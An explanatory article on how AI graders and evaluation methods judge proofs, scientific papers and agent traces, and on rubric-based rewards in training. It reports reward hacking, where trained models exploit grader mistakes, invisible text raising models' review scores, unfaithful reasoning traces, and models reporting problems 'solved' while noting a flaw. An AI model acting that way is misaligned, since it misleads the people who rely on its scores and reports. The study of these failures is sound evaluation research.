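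Splitting a rubric into separate criteria does not remove leniency. Suppose a response meets 15 of 25 equally weighted criteria, so it deserves 60%. If the grader correctly credits all 15 but also wrongly credits 3 of the other 10, it reports 72%, which is above LifeSciBench's 70% threshold. Random errors in both directions tend to cancel out over 25 verdicts, but errors from habitually accepting vague statements add up because they all raise the score.

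### What helps a model grade a proof

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test for graders because one false step can invalidate an otherwise polished argument. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. They varied what the automated grader received along with the problem and the proof. In the table, a marking scheme is a rubric for a single problem, with points for each main step and deductions for particular gaps. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, with the bias in brackets.

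| Extra material | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.71 (+1.03) | 2.11 (+1.50) | 3.00 (+2.61) |
| Reference solution | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 2.37 (+1.89) |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.83 (+1.00) |
| Both | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.06 (+0.30) | 1.34 (+0.63) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, all six models tested graded too leniently, especially on weak proofs. On proofs that experts scored from 0 to 2, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many. The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution, and only o3 graded better with both than with the scheme alone. A reference solution can also mislead graders, because they tend to trust a supplied answer even when it is wrong.

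Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. The most common serious fault was awarding points for merely stating a lemma or formula. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution step by step, whereas an experienced human marker might give partial credit for proving a weaker version of the result by any method. Because models wrote all the schemes, the experiment does not show whether human-written ones would work better.

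The experts graded with the same marking schemes as the automated grader, though they could depart from them. When Ma and colleagues gave the automated grader a different scheme, newly generated by either the same model or another one, its agreement with the experts fell. Part of the low error in the table therefore arises because the experts and the grader worked from the same point values for each step. Another reasonable scheme would have led to somewhat different grades.

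Their final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both the marking scheme and the reference solution, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its error was 0.93, compared with an average of 0.98 for a single run. Splitting the grading into stages had mixed effects, much as in the RAND study. Asking for a pass/fail verdict and a list of errors before the score reduced the error of the weaker model, o4-mini, from 1.37 to 1.25, but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07.

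ProofGrader still graded some proofs too leniently and others too strictly. It overrated proofs that used impressive techniques or followed the structure of the marking scheme even though a central claim was false, and it treated fatal errors as small gaps in justification. It also sometimes deducted twice for one flaw or penalised an early misstep in a proof that was otherwise correct.

### Forty-eight experts and seven graders

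*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) studied university mathematics rather than competition problems. Five models tried to prove 272 results from late undergraduate and early graduate courses, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the attempts. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs using rubrics that experts had revised. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%, and DeepSeek-V3, whose pass rate was closest to the experts', passed 72.2%.

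A similar pass rate does not mean that the same proofs passed. DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed, and passed 39.6% of those they failed. Its overall pass rate combines the two errors:

0.677 × (1 − 0.123) + 0.323 × 0.396 ≈ 0.594 + 0.128 = 0.722

The wrongly failed proofs offset many of the wrongly passed ones, so the total makes the grading look more accurate than it is. GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest grader overall. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores and a mean absolute error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed.

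Leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 too low, apparently because it penalised proofs for leaving out steps that specialists take for granted. Evaluators can correct a stable bias with a few expert grades, but here they would need some from each field. Otherwise, a tested model's average score could depend on which fields the benchmark includes.

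Two of the graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. Its correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. They conclude that more detailed instructions have little effect on how a model judges mathematics. Marking schemes had a large benefit in the ProofGrader study, where Ma and colleagues compared a grader that knew the key steps of a problem with one that did not. Gonzalez and colleagues instead compared two rubrics for the same problem. Their experts had used only the more permissive rubric, so even a grader that followed the stricter one perfectly would have agreed less with the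 experts.

Models may also favour their own work. In the ProofGrader study, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points and slightly underrated o3's. DeepSeek-R1 also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.96 points, so some of the effect probably comes from Gemini's persuasive writing. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for models of the same family after adjusting for proof quality and each grader's strictness.

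### Cheaper graders

A good marking scheme or reference solution may make grading easy enough for a cheap model. Grayzel tested this on human-graded proofs of 30 competition problems, giving each model a reference solution but no marking scheme. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were far cheaper than the two frontier models of the time.

| Grader | Pass/fail agreement | Kappa | Cost of 200 gradings |
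|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |

The two best cheap models were no worse than the expensive ones, within a margin of five percentage points. The order within the table is much less certain. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, but on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark it scored 84.2%, behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 87.3%. On the ProofGrader dataset, the ranking of the three cheap models reversed, with Gemma-4-31B moving from last to first. An evaluator should therefore test a grader on the material it will grade, even if it did well on similar material.

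The cheap graders also had different biases. On the 0–7 scale, Gemma was about half a point too generous and DeepSeek 0.8 points too strict. Combining them let Grayzel choose which kind of error to reduce. When at least two of the three graders had to pass a proof, the panel passed 91% of the proofs that humans had passed, but 26% of its passes were wrong. Requiring all three to agree lowered these figures to 78% and 15%.

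These results depend on having a reference solution. Grayzel cites another study that used no reference solutions, in which cheap graders trailed frontier models by about 10% in accuracy. For an unsolved problem, then, saving money on the grader may reduce accuracy.

### Reviewing research papers

A research paper has no reference solution, and experts often disagree about its quality. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with reviewers for The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. The model received each paper as a PDF, along with the same rubric as the experts. It had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before scoring the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria.

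On 45 papers, the rank correlation between the model's overall score and the average human score was 0.517. Using an average somewhat inflates the model's figure, because an average of reviewers is less noisy than one reviewer. After an adjustment for this, the correlation was 0.444, compared with 0.432 between pairs of human reviewers. Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that the model is comparable to one more expert rater, but the human figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.66, so the model could be considerably better or worse. The ordinary linear correlation, which is more sensitive to a few large disagreements, was lower for the model (0.34) than for the human pairs (0.57), even without the adjustment.

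The model also gave higher scores than the experts, averaging 80.6 against their 74.2, and it avoided the ends of the scale. A funder relying on its scores would lose the distinctions needed to find the few best papers. On open science (such as sharing data and code), the model's scores were 17 points lower than the experts', but human reviewers did not agree with one another on that criterion at all.

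For 14 of the papers, the researchers compared the written criticisms. GPT-5.2 Pro raised nearly all of the experts' main concerns on some papers and missed important ones on others. The same model also decided which criticisms matched, so people need to check the comparison. The papers and their reviews were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that authors could start writing for the model if editors relied on its scores. In one experiment they cite, text invisible to human readers raised the scores models gave in simulated peer review.

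### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, which makes the grader's mistakes matter much more. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of questions, this favours anything that raises the score, whether that is better reasoning or exploiting the grader's mistakes.

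The dye rubric shows how this could happen. A model trained on it might learn to answer any question about a drug and a dye by writing that the drug may kill cells or only dim the dye, that the laboratory should run a cell-free control, and that the probability of cell death is 60%. This answer would earn full marks on the original question. Suppose that in a new question the laboratory has already run the control and the colour did not fall. Proposing the control again is useless, and 60% is probably too low, but a grader that looks for the familiar phrases could still award most of the points.

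Selecting the best of several responses applies a milder form of the same pressure. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and let automated graders pick the best. When the grader only marked proofs correct or incorrect, the chosen proofs averaged 2.48 out of 7 when scored by humans. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, and the best proof for each problem averaged 4.62. Marking proofs only as correct or incorrect gives the same mark to a complete proof and to one with a serious gap that the grader missed, so it gives little basis for choosing between them.

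Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a full training system called Dr. SCI. It draws on about a million science questions, of which 461,000 have answers that a program can check and 545,000 are open-ended. OpenAI's o3 wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each open-ended question and labelled every item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to penalise. During training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, judges each item separately and also compares the final answer with a reference answer. The reward is

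*R* = (*w*ₐ*j*ₐ + Σ *w*ᵢ*j*ᵢ) / (*w*ₐ + Σ *w*ᵢ)

where *j*ₐ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *j*ᵢ is the verdict on rubric item *i*, and the *w*'s are weights, with the largest for the final answer.

The formula's extra term lowers the reward for wrong answers, but a model can still earn some reward from the rubric alone. If the final answer weighs as much as all the rubric items together, a wrong answer that satisfies every item gets a reward of 0.5, the same as a right answer that satisfies none. The formula therefore does not quite guarantee what Chen and colleagues write, that partial success on the rubric cannot make up for a wrong answer.

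To compare rewards, the researchers trained the same small model in several ways and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and on a version without the answer options. Both tests have reference answers, so a model cannot do well on them merely by writing explanations that the training grader would score highly.

| Training reward | Multiple choice | Without options |
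|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Open-ended questions, right/wrong verdict from a model | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Open-ended questions, rubric average | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Open-ended questions, rubric and final answer | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Program-checked questions only | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Program-checked and open-ended questions together | 54.2 | 24.9 |

Training on a grader model's right/wrong verdicts left the trained model worse at science than before. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model exploits the grader's errors. That is plausible, but training can also collapse for other reasons. A reward that kept rising while test scores fell would be stronger evidence of reward hacking. Training on the plain rubric average helped somewhat, but by their account it also encouraged long answers that earned partial credit without solving the problem.

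A rising rubric score is not enough to show that training has worked. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, instead of having the model write out its verdicts. On science rubrics, this raised the macro F1 with GPT-4o from 0.443 to 0.835. Training with this grader raised another model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to only 0.594, and grading took about ten times as long.

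This makes rubric training much cheaper, but the rubric score alone cannot show how much of the increase comes from better reasoning, because training rewarded the model for meeting the same kind of criteria. The classifier learned GPT-4o's mistakes along with its good judgements. When Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts on general (not scientific) questions by hand, they agreed with about 91% of them by weight. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, where a model in training can most easily raise its score without improving its answers.

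### Protecting the reward

In the Dr. SCI experiments, adding the final answer to the rubric reward improved the score on questions without answer options by 4.9 points over the plain rubric average. Mixing in questions that a program can check raised the score to 24.9, the best result, but that run also used 50% more questions than the others.

Another possible safeguard is to pass a response only when a panel of graders agrees unanimously. False passes are especially harmful in training because they reward the model for flawed responses, and requiring unanimity cut them from 26% to 15% of the passes in Grayzel's proofs. However, Grayzel did not use the panel for training, and a model trained against three graders may learn to exploit the mistakes that all three make. Developers can check for this by periodically having experts, or a grader not used in training, mark a sample of responses.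 If the training reward rises but the independent marks do not, the model is probably learning to satisfy the graders.

The final-answer check needs a reference answer for every open-ended question. A laboratory that does not yet know whether its drug kills cells has no reference answer for that question. It can train its model on older questions with settled answers, but the model's reward on the new question would depend on the rubric alone.

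## Grading the steps of an investigation

A rubric usually grades a finished answer. When an agent runs its own experiments, its trace also records its first hypothesis, how the agent tested it, and whether the agent revised it after a contrary result. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that such traces are usually too long for people to review, so evaluators have language models label the steps and then search the labels for patterns.

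### A trace as a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues turn each trace into a graph. Every step is a node, labelled as a hypothesis (H), a test (T), evidence (E), a judgement (J) or a commitment to an answer (C). Arrows show which hypothesis a test addresses, which result the test produced and what the agent concluded from that result. A revision is an arrow from an old hypothesis to its replacement.

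Suppose an agent investigating the drug and the dye starts with the hypothesis that the drug kills cells. It doubles the dose, finds that the colour gets weaker still, and remarks that the effect grows with the dose. It adds in passing that the surviving cells are probably slower too. Then it mixes the drug with dye that has already turned, with no cells present, and the colour does not change. It reports that the drug kills cells, citing the effect of the dose.

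```
H1  The drug kills cells
 |
 |--tests--> T1  Double the dose
 |            '--observes--> E1  Colour weaker still
 |                            '--informs--> J1  Effect grows with dose
 |                                           '--informs--> C  Drug kills cells
 |
 '--tests--> T2  Drug + turned dye, no cells
              '--observes--> E2  Colour unchanged      [IGNORED RESULT]

H2  Surviving cells are slower too                     [UNTESTED CLAIM]
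```

H2 is an untested claim because no arrow leads from it to a test. E2 has no arrow to a judgement, a hypothesis or the final answer, so it is an ignored result. The answer is right, and E2 is the best evidence for it, since it counts against the explanation that the drug merely dims the dye. The agent instead relied on the dose result, which both explanations predict. Neither an outcome score nor a rubric that covered only whether the agent ran the control would reveal this.

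Real traces contain similar lapses. In one from Ríos-García and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out the structure of a molecule and requested a list of candidates with the right formula. The correct answer was among the 20 candidates, but the agent never used the list and kept guessing structures one at a time. In another, it noticed that a simulated spectrum showed six hydrogen atoms where the measured one showed three, and wrote that the compound could not be an isopropyl ester. It then submitted the isopropyl ester, dismissing the mismatch as a simulation error.

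### How often agents ignore evidence

The April 2026 study covers more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks spanned eight domains, from molecular simulations with a well-defined procedure to identifying unknown ions in a simulated laboratory. The graph analysis used a sample of 626 traces.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| A result that the agent never used | 68% |
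| A hypothesis that the agent never tested | 53% |
| No revision of any hypothesis | 71% |
| A revision prompted by a contrary result | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these agents can carry out scientific workflows but do not reason scientifically, and that they reason in much the same way whatever the task demands.

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, so the share of evidence that agents ignored could be much lower. If an agent has a 95% chance of using each result and receives 20 results, the chance that it leaves at least one unused is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Every tool output also counts as evidence, even a list of files. That may be why the rate was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows and lowest, at 60%, in tasks that required agents to test hypotheses.

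The figures on revision are also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Contradictions that the agent leaves unresolved are a more direct sign of stubbornness. They appeared in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all the traces, including its own. It labelled the steps of each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, then went through the windows again to add the arrows, with a supporting quotation for each. Three experts reviewed its work on 25 traces. They agreed with the model's labels 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time, but the kappa among the experts was only 0.067, largely because nearly every verdict was "correct". For the same reason, the check provides little evidence that experts would agree on which labels were wrong.

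A bigger problem is that the method counts a result as ignored when an arrow is missing. The experts appear to have judged only the labels and arrows the model produced, and a model can get all of those right while overlooking others. Several features of the method make missing arrows likely. The model was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. The windows can separate a result from a step that uses it much later. The rules also don't allow an arrow from a result straight to the next test, so an agent that reads a list of files and silently opens the right one may appear to have ignored the list. The true rate of ignored evidence is therefore probably below 68%, though the excerpts clearly show that the problem is real.

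There is no obvious sign that Claude was lenient towards itself. It found ignored evidence in 81% of its own traces, compared with 77% of GPT-4o's and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. But Claude also made the most tool calls, which gave it more results to overlook, and it was the best performer on the tasks. A count of traces with at least one lapse can thus make a thorough agent look worse than one that gathers little evidence. (A passage in the paper's appendix gives different percentages from its own table, so the figures for individual models are best treated as approximate.)

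### Measuring the value of an experiment

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) uses a narrower task to measure how well agents choose experiments. The task has 200 simulated chemical reaction systems. In each, a catalyst helps turn a starting material (the substrate) into a product by one of 20 possible mechanisms. The agent has the list of mechanisms and five rounds of experiments. In each round it chooses the starting amounts of substrate, catalyst and product. A program then simulates the reaction, adds noise, and reports how well each mechanism fits all the data so far. The agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits best after five rounds. Because the program does the fitting, success depends on how informative the agent's experiments were.

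*Expected information gain* measures how informative an experiment is likely to be before anyone runs it. It starts from the entropy of the current probabilities, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

In the dye example, the probabilities are 60% for cell death and 40% for a dimmed dye, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment is this entropy minus the average entropy remaining afterwards.

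Suppose that in the cell-free control the colour falls with a probability of 90% if the drug dims the dye and 10% if it kills cells. There are two possible results:

- The colour falls, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The probability of a dimmed dye rises to 0.36/0.42, or 86%, and 0.59 bits of uncertainty remain.
- The colour stays the same, with a probability of 0.58. The probability of cell death rises to 0.54/0.58, or 93%, and 0.36 bits remain.

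The expected information gain is 0.97 − (0.42 × 0.59 + 0.58 × 0.36), or about 0.51 bits. Answer C proposes repeating the original experiment with more dishes. If a weaker colour is equally likely under both explanations, the gain from this is 0, because the result would leave the probabilities at 60% and 40%.

A grader can use this measure without knowing which explanation is correct, but needs a list of the possible ones and the probability of each result under each. An explanation missing from the list, such as a drug that slows the cells' metabolism, cannot affect the calculation.

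Kuroki and colleagues used an approximate version as a reference method. After each round, a program simulated 100 possible experiments under every mechanism and chose the one with the highest expected gain. This method identified the mechanism in more systems than any of the ten language models did. The language models had no such simulator, so two simple baselines are a fairer comparison. One spreads its five experiments evenly over the possible conditions, and it identified the mechanism in 46.5% of the systems. The other, Bayesian optimisation, uses earlier results to predict which conditions will leave the least uncertainty, and it did so in 42.5%.

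Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.0%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both scored 47.0%, about the same as the better baseline, and the other five models scored near or below the weaker baseline. With 200 systems, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the baselines is convincing but Claude's is not.

### Four steps, scored from 0 to 2

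To find out what separated the models, Kuroki and colleagues also scored the reasoning behind each choice of experiment. A step scores 0 if the trace does not show it at all.

| Step | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Belief update | Names some of the best-fitting mechanisms but misses or misranks others | Names the leading group correctly |
| Hypothesis discrimination | Describes broad differences between families of mechanisms | Identifies the particular reaction steps or catalyst states that differ |
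| Experiment design | Proposes an experiment loosely related to the difference | Proposes one that directly probes it |
| Prediction | Makes vague or general predictions | Predicts a specific, observable result for each mechanism |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded 120 traces from each model, but the grades each gave its own traces were not counted. Almost all the models did well on belief update, and most did well on discrimination. The strong models also did well on design and prediction, where the weaker ones often lost points.

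One pair of traces shows the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 were considering the same few mechanisms. Gemini proposed running the reaction with very little substrate, because one mechanism needs a second substrate molecule and would stall, while two others would keep going. Mistral correctly noted that its two leading mechanisms differed in whether the catalyst's activation was reversible. But it then proposed adding some product, which does not directly test that difference, and did not specify what result would distinguish the two.

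Across the ten models, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.92 for the design score and 0.74 for the prediction score. To check the automated graders, two researchers with chemistry expertise graded these two steps in 60 traces, without seeing the models' names or the automated grades. The table gives rank correlations between the models' average scores.

| Step | Between the two experts | Expert 1 and automated graders | Expert 2 and automated graders |
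|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Experiment design | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The expert check supports the prediction scores well. Its support is weaker for the design scores, which are the best predictor of success, because the 95% confidence intervals for both 0.60 and 0.58 include zero. Among the traces that neither grader had written, none received a 0 for design from both, so the check could not show whether the graders recognise a really bad experiment.

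The automated graders also scored only the text, not how informative the proposed experiment turned out to be, so a well-argued but useless experiment could score 2. Evaluators could use the simulator to check for this by comparing the design score with the experiment's expected information gain.

### Why the two studies differ

Ríos-García and colleagues describe failures that persist across models, while Kuroki and colleagues find that strong models do well at every step. The results probably differ partly because of the age of the models. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, was among the weaker ones in *Beyond Accuracy*, with an accuracy of 42.0% and a lower score than most for telling hypotheses apart. Ríos-García and colleagues did not test the strongest models in *Beyond Accuracy*. Both studies leave out the newest models, so neither establishes how current agents behave.

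The tasks matter at least as much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the agent receives all the hypotheses in advance and a fresh table of fits after every experiment. It is also prompted to keep several mechanisms in mind and not to commit too early. To update its beliefs, it then only has to read the table correctly. Many agents in the April study had to think of the hypotheses themselves, decide which outputs mattered, and remember them over a budget of 20 to 40 model calls. Those conditions make it much easier to lose track of a result.

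The same agent would also score differently under the two methods. Kuroki and colleagues grade each round separately and average the grades, so an agent that reasons well in 19 rounds out of 20 gets a high score. Ríos-García and colleagues record whether a lapse occurs anywhere in the run, so the same agent would often fail.

The results are therefore compatible. Strong models can reason well about an experiment when the prompt sets out the alternatives and the evidence, but agents on longer, less structured tasks often leave questions unresolved. Applying both scoring methods to the same traces would show how much of the remaining difference is real.

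### Visible habits and correct answers

Step scores assume that certain habits, such as testing hypotheses and admitting doubt, are signs of good reasoning. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this on 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models, most of them small. GPT-4o recorded which behaviours each trace contained, and the researchers computed

Lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

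The table gives the lift in percentage points, first across all the text-only models and then across repeated attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, at the same mathematics question.

| Behaviour | All text-only models | Same question, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 |
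| Expressing doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Training models to reason at length greatly increased the last three behaviours but hardly changed the first. The figure for doubt is probably negative because models express more doubt about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong. When the question was the same, doubt made almost no difference. Self-correction was most useful after a mistake. Among traces with at least one detected failure, those that contained self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often.

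The large figure for calibrated confidence is somewhat suspect because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling. It may have called an argument overconfident just because the answer was wrong, much as the physics graders with the answer key could infer a flaw from a wrong answer. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that correct answers with flawed reasoning rarely got the calibrated-confidence label, but GPT-4o also decided which reasoning was flawed.

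The low figure for hypothesis testing shows that a grader should not award points merely because a trace contains words like "alternatively" or "I'm not sure". Asking for such language can also lower accuracy. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on one set of mathematics problems and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another. The low figure is not evidence against running experiments, because the questions already contained all the information the models would get, and "hypothesis testing" meant considering alternatives or working through cases.

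Kuroki and colleagues found a similar gap between appearance and performance when they told nine models to work through the four steps. Average prediction scores rose for all nine, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero. A developer who trained a model on the prediction score might therefore get better-looking traces without better experiments.

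### Noticing a problem and still reporting it as solved

A model's argument can also be better than its official answer. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was physically impossible because of one changed value or assumption. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

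In one impossible problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads would lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem states that a gauge there shows it 2.84 mm lower. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

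Fable 5.1 and two other recent Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem. Software that read only the status would miss the flaw, and in five cases even the explanation field of the structured answer left out the correction. AI coders decided which replies stated the flaw, and no human checked their labels. Separate numerical checks did confirm that the answers fitted corrected problems. Eight of the 12 cases were beam problems like this one, so the pattern may be less common in other kinds of problems.

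The opposite mismatch also occurred. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 valid ones, and each time it cited only the difficulty of computing by hand, so its ten correct rejections are not evidence that it can spot a flaw.

The wording of the status field had a large effect. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to 30 out of 30, and the older Opus 4.8's from 9 to 30. But Opus 4.8 then solved 19 of the valid problems, down from 24. Opus 5 was also erratic under the original wording, with 23, 26 and 29 rejections in three earlier runs. To find out whether a model recognises flaws, evaluators therefore need to read its argument as well as the status, and to include valid problems so that a model cannot do well by rejecting everything.

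### The written argument and the hidden process

The main objection to grading steps is that a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. A trace is called *faithful* if the reasons in it are the ones that determined the answer. *Research with AI Agents* cites evidence that language models follow social biases in their answers without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues warn that a trace may be incomplete or written after the model has settled on an answer.

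How much this matters depends on what the grader wants to know. A written argument can be good or bad regardless of where it came from. If an agent cites a properly run cell-free control and draws the right conclusion from it, the laboratory can check the control and accept the conclusion, even if the agent had settled on "cell death" before running anything. Similarly, mathematicians accept a valid proof however its author thought of it.

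A high score for an agent's argument is not enough to predict what the agent will do next time. Suppose the agent always concludes that a drug kills cells and then writes a suitable justification. Its traces could score well until the test included a drug that dimmed the dye without killing cells. To rule this out, a grader needs evidence about the process that produced the answer.

The reverse mistake is also possible. In the graph above, nothing connects the unchanged colour in the control to the agent's conclusion, but this shows only that the agent did not write down a connection. The result may still have influenced its answer.

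Some parts of a trace are more trustworthy than others. If the software logs every tool call, the log shows which experiments the agent ran and what they returned, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record this information, argues that agents should expose which evidence supports an answer and how each tool contributed to it. A log cannot show how the model weighed a result, but comparing it with the written account can catch false reports. Google Research's *Science One Framework* includes an automated audit of this kind for AI-written papers, which sometimes describe methods that do not match the code.

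To test whether a step affects the answer, evaluators have to change something and see whether the answer changes. Ríos-García and colleagues started new runs from the steps of earlier ones. On two kinds of task that required hypothesis testing, starting from nearly complete traces of failed runs cut the success rate to 12% or less. The contents of a trace clearly affect what the agent does next. However, the replayed steps included tool calls and their results as well as written reasoning, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

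Kuroki and colleagues hid the definitions of the 20 mechanisms from the agent, leaving only the labels M1 to M20 and the fits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed, from 61.0% to 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro can evidently choose good experiments without knowing what the mechanisms are. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that its detailed chemical arguments guided its choices when it had the definitions, though they may have.

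The same approach would work for the ignored control. An evaluator could replay the run until the control's result arrives, change "colour unchanged" to "colour down by 40%", and let the agent continue. Both versions should be run several times. If the agent still concludes that the drug kills cells, it is ignoring the control. If it instead attributes the result to a dimmed dye, it was using the control all along, and the fault is in its written account.

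## Checks that need no reference answer

An evaluator can replay an agent's run with an altered result and check whether the agent's conclusion changes, without knowing the right conclusion. Other checks that need no answer key compare a response with something the evaluator already has, such as a solved problem, a rival response, another attempt at the same question or a planted flaw.

### Usefulness on related problems

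A correct solution to a hard problem usually contains a method that works on similar problems too. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, use this to grade solutions to research-level mathematics. The evaluator needs the problem, some candidate solutions, and one or two related problems with known answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the original problem and one candidate solution in a prompt.
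2. Ask a model to solve a related problem with the candidate solution as a guide.
3. Compare the model's final answer with the known one.
4. Repeat this many times for each related problem, and score the candidate by the share of correct answers.

With *K* related problems and *T* attempts at each, the score of candidate *C* is

*U*(*C*) = Σ *v*ₖₜ / (*KT*)

where *v*ₖₜ is 1 if attempt *t* at problem *k* is right and 0 if it is wrong.

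One of the problems reduces to counting the "left cells" of a symmetry group called D₈, which has 11,504 of them. A plausible but wrong solution counts a different kind of object and gets 170. The related problem is to find the number of left cells in another group, E₇, so a model that follows the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects again.

Mathematicians wrote 70 original problems and 122 related ones. Each original problem came with an expert's solution and nine solutions by models, four correct and five wrong, which people had checked by reading the derivations. For comparison, the models that solved the related problems also graded each candidate solution from 1 to 10. Both methods used 64 runs. The table's last two columns give the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one. Random scoring would give about 50%.

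| Model | Top-scored solution is correct: grading | Same: usefulness | Correct outscores wrong: grading | Same: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

The usefulness check also continued to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions on problems the model could hardly ever solve, where direct grading became much weaker. To find out why, Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had rated above average as a grader but that scored below average for usefulness. Of these, 71% skipped steps a reader would need. A grader may accept a polished summary with a gap, but such a summary gives a solver little help. Because the researchers chose cases in which the usefulness check was right, the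 analysis does not explain the check's mistakes.

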